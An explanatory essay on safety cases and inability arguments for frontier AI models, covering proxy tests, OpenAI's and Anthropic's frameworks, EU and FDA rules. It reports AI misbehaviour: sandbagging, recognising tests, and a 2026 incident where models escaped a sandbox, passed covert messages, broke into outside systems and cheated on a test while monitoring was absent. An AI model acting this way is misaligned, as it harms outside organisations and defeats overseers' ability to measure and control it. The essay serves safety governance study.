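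#### Predicting the damage from the data

If developers could predict from the training data how it would change a model, they could safely skip some of the tests after training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well forecasters can currently make such predictions. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to see which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. Forecasters had to predict the results from the data and a description of the model.

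The score was the chance that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and a purpose-built system scored 0.80. This system used a language model to inspect the training data and a simple statistical formula to combine the findings with how often each misbehaviour had appeared in other models.

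That is a real improvement, but it would not justify leaving out a test. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the system was right about 70% of the time. In the original test set, the misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases. If the system makes both kinds of mistake equally often, then after a reassuring forecast the probability is still:

(0.22 × 0.3) ÷ ((0.22 × 0.3) + (0.78 × 0.7)) ≈ 0.11

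A developer who relied on the forecast would dismiss a hazard with a probability of about one in nine, even though a short test of the finished model would usually take very little effort.

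## Arguing that an AI model is not capable enough to be dangerous

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, test them for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide which other safety measures they can skip. If a model cannot help anybody make a biological weapon, its developer does not need to train it to refuse requests for that help, watch for users who ask, or pay testers to find out whether those protections work. Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the claim that such measures are unnecessary because the model is unable to do the harm.

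### What the argument claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument from inability step by step and compares it with three others, using the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby who cannot walk yet (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be able to steal the diamond but firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues expected AI developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as their systems became more powerful.

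To argue that an AI model is not capable enough to be dangerous, a developer must show that it could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power and no restrictions, just as a baby could not steal a diamond even if the museum left the door open. As long as this is true, it is a very good reason to leave out safeguards. A robot whose motor is too weak to crush anybody is safe whoever is on duty, whereas the warehouse company's premise about children fails when a guard breaks the rules as a favour to a friend.

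Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as strong evidence for weak models, but expect it to fail for very capable ones. A model that could do half the intellectual work in a large economy could probably also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. AI companies undermine the argument's premise themselves by spending billions of dollars to make their models more capable, whereas the premise at Fukushima failed because of new evidence about the sea.

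The argument has six premises:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which users or the model could cause the harm.
2. They have designed safe "proxy tasks", which the model could do if it were able to carry out any of those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks as it learns or as people modify it.
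6. The testers are about as good as real users, and the model itself, at finding harmful strategies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out this argument for cyberattacks. In its main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses a model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on the acceptable risk because they think it would give a false impression of precision.

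### The six premises

#### The testers have identified the threats

Nobody can list every way to misuse a general-purpose model. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret, so a company's testers may not know about them.

Goemans and colleagues reply that testers need only cover the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. After release, the developer watches for kinds of attack that nobody foresaw, revises the safety case if one appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency.

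The first part of this reply assumes that models find the same things difficult as people do. A program that can read a million lines of code overnight may fail a beginner's exercise and still find a flaw that a human expert would miss. The second part depends on the developer noticing in time and being willing to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list both as weaknesses. The second part also fails if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

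#### The proxy tasks stand in for the real harm

Testing directly whether a model can attack a power grid would be dangerous, so testers use substitutes. For cyberattacks these are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a practice system. The reasoning runs:

- If the model could help with the real attack, it could do the exercise.
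- It cannot do the exercise.
- So it cannot help with the real attack.

If a model fails an exercise, it follows that the model can't carry out the attack only if the exercise requires nothing that the attack doesn't. Otherwise, the model may have failed because it lacks a skill that the attack doesn't need.

Testers can support the link by giving the same exercises to people. If apprentices score 60% and non-experts with a search engine score 20%, a non-expert who scores 25% with the model's help is still well below apprentice level. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to review the choice of tasks.

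OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws, says that failing some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that a model can pass them without having reached that level. A good proxy test is deliberately easier than the dangerous task it stands in for, so some harmless models will pass it.

#### The model fails the tasks

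A few failures are weak evidence that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time has a 54% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row (0.97²⁰), so testers may well conclude that it cannot do the task. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 99.8% chance of at least one success, which is enough if the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

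The model may also fail because the testers worded the task badly. Careful wording can greatly improve a model's results, as can *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a task in stages. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep refining both until further work brings little improvement, and they want independent reviewers to read the records of individual attempts.

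A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That December, the British testing group Apollo Research reported that several leading models had given wrong answers on purpose in an arithmetic test, after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove their knowledge of arithmetic. The test was contrived, because the researchers had placed this information where the models would find it, but it showed that models could sandbag when given a reason to.

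To do badly only in tests, a model also has to recognise them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. By May 2026 OpenAI's governance framework treated both abilities as basic. The lowest tier of its scale for the risk of losing control of a model includes, as an example, a model that can understand it is being tested if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to.

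These two experiments mean that a low score needs other supporting evidence, even though neither shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real safety test. The next premise is meant to provide that evidence.

#### Training would have brought the ability out

Testers can try to expose a hidden ability by training the model to use it. They do the proxy tasks themselves, record each step, and fine-tune the model to imitate those steps. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence of inability than failure on an ordinary test. Reinforcement learning is less informative because it can only strengthen successful behaviour that the model already tries.

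Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why imitation might fail to reveal an ability. The model may do the task differently from the way shown in the recordings. The testers may have too few examples, or the training may go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. They admit that the assumptions behind this method "are currently not well understood".

Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not resist such training without a sudden, large jump in ability, and that developers could look for such a jump by tracking performance from one model to the next. This is a reasonable defence against a scheming model, but it does not help against a foreign intelligence service that could use its private collection of software flaws to train the model on better examples than the testers have.

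OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires testers to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with its most powerful settings and the best scaffolding available. Even so, it treats the result of any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in use. An inability argument requires a ceiling, which the developer can get only by adding an allowance for what the test missed and justifying the size of that allowance.

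#### The model will stay unable

A model can gain abilities after testing. Users may fine-tune it or connect it to new tools, and some systems keep learning during use. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring the model after release, or forecast its abilities from the computing power used to train it. Under OpenAI's framework, a major change in how people can use a model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the network), can lead to a new assessment.

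The framework also exempts models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from a model it has found to be below the High level of a dangerous ability. These models ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. This saves a lot of repeated work, and a compressed copy is usually weaker than the original. But the exemption has the same structure as the omissions in earlier sections, because a reason to believe that abilities have increased would most likely come from a test.

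#### The testers are as good as the attackers

A company may have a few dozen people looking for harmful uses of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some strategies. They ask only that the testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the people likely to attempt serious harm. To judge this, the company has to work out who those people are, what resources they have and how determined they might be.

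It is easier to show that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous when used by a lone amateur than when used by a state. It is hardest to show this for methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, asking existing models to write out their reasoning before answering made them considerably more capable. A team that tested a model shortly before this technique appeared would have underestimated the model through no fault of its own.

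### How much the margin can carry

The usual reply to these objections is to leave a margin of safety. Developers test easier versions of the dangerous task and show that the model cannot do even those. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they find it hard to rule out that better scaffolding or other changes after release will make AI systems dangerous, so they want a large margin.

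A margin of this kind can make up for several faults at once, including clumsy prompts and undiscovered techniques, but it shrinks as capabilities improve. Suppose a model can do security tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and a serious attack would take that person 16 hours. If the length of task that new models can manage doubles every four months, the margin lasts four doublings, or 16 months. If better scaffolding lets the current model handle tasks four times as long, two of those four doublings are gone without any new training.

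The six premises also have to hold together. If each had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The argument would then have about a one in four chance of containing a flaw. As with the collider reports, a flawed argument does not mean the disaster will happen. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe while a model is in use. To stay below that, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be under about 0.4%. This is easy to believe of GPT-2 but much harder to believe of a model that already finds flaws in real software, even if it has failed the particular exercises in the test.

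### OpenAI's five criteria

An inability argument starts only after somebody has decided which abilities to test for. OpenAI makes that decision with the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework*, all of which a danger has to meet:

- *Plausible*: somebody can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would lead to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
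- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost, or with so little skill.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

"Plausible" here is much weaker than "credible" in reactor engineering, because it requires a pathway but no particular probability. The child in the warehouse would count as plausible, since anyone can describe how she might get in. Most of the screening therefore happens under the other four criteria.

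The measurability criterion is the most awkward of these. OpenAI puts a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown among its Research Categories because the descriptions of how this might cause harm are not yet mature enough. It also puts nuclear weapons there, partly because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. OpenAI must apply safeguards when a tracked ability reaches set levels, but for a research category it gives a "potential response" and promises further work.

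OpenAI has a fair defence, since nobody can know when to act on a threshold that nobody can measure. Under the decision rule for checks, a test with a very low chance of detection is not worth running. But that does not make the safeguard unnecessary, and a company that could not measure a danger might sensibly apply the safeguard anyway.

An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but the severity criterion excluded it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society as a whole has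 to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused the company.

A year later, OpenAI brought the subject partly back by listing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework also counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the older document. OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

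The "net new" criterion is useful because it compares each model with the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, each step could look too small to matter, even if the steps added up to a new way of killing people.

### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

Under the framework, each new frontier model goes through automated tests with a threshold fixed in advance. If it scores below the threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action.

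In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because their capabilities were limited. According to its tests, even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. OpenAI added that this would soon change.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions with models that they had not shown to be dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High ability in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February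 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Its governance framework of May 2026 says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

Under the earlier approach, an unclear test result left the model without extra safeguards, but the later approach requires them unless the developer has good evidence for leaving them out. The UK nuclear regulator similarly refuses to accept an unsupported claim that a pressure vessel is robust.

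One drawback of the reversal is that safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, including security staff's efforts to repair the flaws that a model could find. The reversal can also be taken too far, because nobody can completely rule anything out. As with the dropped pencil, somebody still has to decide which possibilities deserve a response.

#### Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, had reached Critical, the highest level in the framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company based this judgment on strong results in its own tests and on expert opinion, not just on a bare possibility. It paused work on Astra that did not meet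 stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

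The precaution was justified in this case, but one case is not enough to tell how often it will be. A company that applied safeguards to a harmless model might never find out that they were unnecessary.

Once Astra had reached this level, OpenAI could not argue that the model was incapable of causing harm, so it used the other kinds of argument. It would first give a small group of testers access to the most advanced security functions, and monitors would stop suspicious activity. OpenAI also presented evidence that Astra behaved better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had built a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried.

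That is a large difference, but whether the model recognizes the test matters at least as much here as it does for inability. A model that suspected a trap would also leave the bait alone. Even if the model never took the bait in 100 runs, the rule of three implies that its true rate of doing so could still be 3%.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code, as High in cybersecurity. Critics, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework by not applying the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not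 shown this ability.

Each side could cite the text of OpenAI's framework. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses the model widely internally. That requirement does not mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards of this kind and criticised the framework for this.

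OpenAI's reading rests on the neighbouring column, which explains the danger. According to that column, a model that could get round OpenAI's technical controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's protection against every other risk. Under a separate table, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and a High ability in any tracked area. Listing this report as a response to autonomy would be odd if High cyber ability were enough by itself.

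A third passage, in the framework's appendix, supports the critics. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On this reading, OpenAI would have to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the safeguards report if it relied on that claim, and could not use it as a reason to skip the report.

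The wording is unclear enough that neither reading is absurd, but OpenAI's position has a weakness under both. OpenAI left out the safeguards because it argued that the model was not capable enough of acting autonomously, yet autonomy is one of the Research Categories, whose threat models OpenAI had described as not yet mature. "The model has not shown this ability" is also a weaker claim than "the model does not have it". OpenAI applied cybersecurity protections as a precaution against what the model might be able to do. It was less cautious about autonomy, although it had said that the danger came from the two combined.

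OpenAI could answer that the rule would have no limit if it required misalignment safeguards for every model with an unmeasured ability. That would be a good reason to set the level of autonomy, and the tests for it, before the next release.

### The July 2026 test incidents

Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. This is harmless if the model turns out to be weak, but if it is strong, the test is one of the most dangerous settings in which to run it.

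In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

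The models were mainly trying to cheat. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many copies of the model were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They searched other people's systems for answers. Some had read about how the test was scored and wrongly believed that the right answer alone would not be enough, so they kept going after they had it.

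This is also evidence about test recognition. The models knew they were being tested, reasoned about how the scoring worked, and took extreme steps to get a better score, which is the opposite of sandbagging.

#### Which runs had monitors

OpenAI already had a system that read its models' written reasoning and raised an alarm at signs of misbehaviour, but the system did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of its best models and its main reinforcement learning runs. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

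OpenAI has not said that it judged an escape from a test to be impossible. It ranked its activities by risk and checked the riskiest ones, which is how engineers with limited resources ought to work. Monitoring is also expensive: the company estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

The ranking is still hard to defend. By OpenAI's account, staff use and main training runs were risky because they combined a capable model with tools and network access. The cybersecurity tests also had capable models and tools, along with tasks that rewarded breaking into things, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The remaining protection was the sandbox. OpenAI had tested it, but was still relying on the models being unable to find unknown flaws in it, which was the ability the tests were meant to measure. The models found such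 flaws and escaped through them.

OpenAI had also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw a model leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July the company repaired the system that the models had been misusing and restarted the tests. The managers in charge of the repair did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They fixed a fault without learning that it was part of a larger problem, as the maker of the Therac-25 did after the first injuries.

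OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a replay of the incident, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape. A replay is an easy test, because the company had already studied the incident closely and knew what to look for. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

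#### What the incident said about ability

The break-in also provided a kind of evidence that no proxy task can. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The article's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Sol had played a smaller part in the attack, and the research model behind most of it was of comparable scale.

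The two positions do not quite conflict, since several hundred copies of a model working together may achieve what one cannot. But the framework's definition of Critical includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, and here the models had not received even that. OpenAI had not intended the copies to work together, and an assessment of copies working alone would have missed what they could do as a group.

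Anthropic also disclosed that month that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. This was a simpler failure than OpenAI's, because inspecting the set-up before a test can reveal a configuration error, whereas OpenAI had inspected its sandbox and missed flaws that nobody knew about. In both cases, the safety of people outside the company depended on the test staying contained.

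#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use of the model with tools. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools and had introduced safety cases. The company trains these models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. This last measure tests the sandbox on the assumption that the models may well be able to escape it.

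## How to keep a justified omission valid

A premise that justified skipping a check can fail years later, when the people who accepted it have moved to other projects. Developers cannot always prevent this, but they can prepare to notice and respond. They have to write the premise in a form that someone can check, and decide in advance what would make them reconsider it and what they would do then. Regulators and AI companies already run several schemes of this kind, which differ mainly in who decides that a premise has failed and which earlier version they compare a changed system with.

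### What to write down

The warehouse company's premise is better recorded as "no child is on the warehouse floor while a robot is running", because an observation could show that to be false. "Children are not allowed on site" stays true even while a child is standing in front of a robot.

Even this version is hard to monitor, because the company would learn it was wrong only when the event it wants to avoid had happened. It is better to watch for a more frequent event that can lead to that one. Suppose two people a week get onto the floor without a badge, and one in 50 of them is a child. A child then gets in about twice a year, so a company that watches only for children will wait nearly six months on average for its first warning. If it counts everybody without a badge, it will usually have a warning within days.

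The record should name the person who accepted the premise and list the evidence that person had. Without that list, an engineer who later hears about a cleaner's daughter can't tell whether the company had already considered such cases. The record should also state the limits of use, such as the site, the working hours, the robot's top speed and the version of the detector. The Ariane 5 inquiry recommended that engineers check their assumptions against limits like these.

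Reopening triggers are events that oblige the company to reconsider the hazard. Some are the company's own decisions, such as retraining the detector, and managers can make reconsidering the hazard part of approving them. Others happen outside the company, such as a nursery opening next door, so someone has to check for them. A fixed review date helps catch missed triggers, but with an annual review, a premise can be false for most of a year before anyone checks it.

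The record must also include the action to take when a trigger occurs. TEPCO had an estimate of a 15-metre tsunami and kept studying it. A rule requiring immediate temporary protection and a decision by a set date would have made it much harder to keep studying the estimate without acting.

### UL 4600: an answer for every topic

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, first published in 2020. It requires the developer to produce a safety case and provides long lists of items for the case to cover. The strictest items allow no exceptions. For many others, the developer may argue that the item does not apply to the vehicle or give a reason for leaving it out.

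This makes a missing test much less ambiguous. If the warehouse company used such a list and it included children, the safety case would need either a test or an argument about the gate. An assessor could recognize a blank entry as a defect without knowing anything about warehouses.

The lists in UL 4600 are only as good as the experience they draw on, and the standard doesn't set a minimum level of safety for a vehicle. A developer can fill an entry with a weak argument. UL 4600 relies on independent assessment to catch this, and whether it does depends largely on whether the assessor challenges the reasons or only confirms that they exist.

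The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. Suppose a safety case claims that a car loses track of a visible pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 encounters. If the fleet's records show a rate of once in 20,000, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anybody. The developer then has to fix the argument, the car or both.

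### The FDA: which software changes need a new review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medium-risk medical devices after the maker shows that they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. The maker must apply again if it changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to what the device is for. The maker decides whether a change meets this test. If it concludes that it need not apply, it records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can later ask to see.

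Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change to a device's software generally requires a new application if it could create a new risk of serious harm or alter an existing one, if it adds or alters a protection against such harm, or if it could significantly affect how well the device works clinically. A change that only strengthens security, or only returns the software to its cleared specification, usually doesn't require one.

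The maker has to compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared. Like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, this keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed. If a program that finds 95% of fractures loses half a percentage point in each of ten updates, the comparison shows the full drop to 90%.

Developers of learned systems may want to retrain them often, and filing a new application each time would be slow. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a device together with a plan for future changes, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance for AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

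For example, a maker might plan to retrain its fracture-detection program on images from new scanners, and to release each new version only if it finds at least 95% of fractures on every type of scanner. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release versions that meet this standard without submitting another application. A plan written for adults would not cover a version for children.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the maker and the regulator agree on the test before the maker has a finished update it is eager to sell. But the test covers only the hazards people had in mind when they wrote the plan. Approved plans are also fairly new, so there is little evidence yet about how well they protect patients over many updates.

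### The EU: "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer omit some checks on a model if it resembles one that was acceptable. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

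The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". The developer must know enough about this model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The model must also have passed the Code's full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets these conditions:

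- After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

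The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and whatever it does not know about the reference model.

If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models, and need not publish a summary of its report on the model. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and send the report to the EU's AI Office.

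The phrase about known differences is the weak point. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might give malicious advice even if it scores no higher than its parent on any test of ability. A developer that had not looked for this would not know of the difference. The requirement to look for new risks offers some protection if the developer thinks of this one.

Small increases could also accumulate. The conditions do not expressly bar a developer from using a "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next one, once the "similarly safe" model has completed its own assessment. If ten successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, and the developer judged each increase harmless, the last would score about 22% higher than the original reference (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). The FDA's comparison with the last cleared version is safer against this kind of accumulation.

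A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or carry out everything it had skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a model when the reason for not checking it no longer holds. Other parts of the Code may require faster action, because a developer must update its report within a reasonable time once it has grounds to think its case for the model has been materially undermined.

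Those other parts come close to a full premise record. The developer lists conditions under which its case would no longer hold, and must revisit the case if one of them occurs. It must also revisit the case after a material change in the model's abilities, tools or use, and after a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. If a deliberate change to the model requires an updated assessment, the developer must finish it before releasing the change.

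### Anthropic's triggers, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, includes rules for reassessing its models. The first version required the company to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities every three months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute" had risen fourfold or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. A fourfold rise meant that the model had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power. The executive in charge of the policy could also order an assessment. Otherwise, the policy stated, "no further testing is necessary."

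This rule defines exactly when the developer may skip the check. It also requires the developer to compare each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. Two successive improvements of 2.5 times would each fall below the limit, but together they make 6.25 times, so the second would trigger an assessment.

The assessment tested much the same premises as any inability argument. Anthropic also had to forecast how the model might improve before the next assessment. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

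The triggers did not suit every hazard, because Anthropic designed them to catch growing abilities rather than changes in a model's character. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code would hardly change a model's effective compute, so up to six months could pass before the policy required a new assessment.

#### The version in force since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer has a compute trigger. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

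The new triggers explicitly cover internal use, which is an improvement because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. But Anthropic judges what counts as "significantly". A fourfold rise was an imperfect measure, and the company was still working out how to calculate it, but it at least gave staff a number to debate.

A Risk Report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be nearly seven months old by the time the next report appears. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in that time (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4). The analyses between reports are supposed to fill this gap.

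Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company can set out its premises so that outsiders can at least see which claims to challenge. It divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including a sudden change as models grow and models that recognise tests more often than the company believes.

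#### How the triggers have performed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

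The company then extended the interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing better. This reason is plausible, and rushed tests are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the company made the change after missing its own three-month deadline by three days.

Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment only for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The policy did not require this report, and Anthropic produced it before the premise that the model was below the threshold had clearly failed.

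The policy now has a different threshold for automated research, which is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Roughly, the second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would have seen without much help from AI. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July.

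On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that this is consistent with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, an assessment the company called uncertain.

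Acting on a forecast is sensible when a threshold takes time to prepare for. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But its wording does not make clear whether that duty has begun if Anthropic as a whole has met the threshold and none of its current models has.

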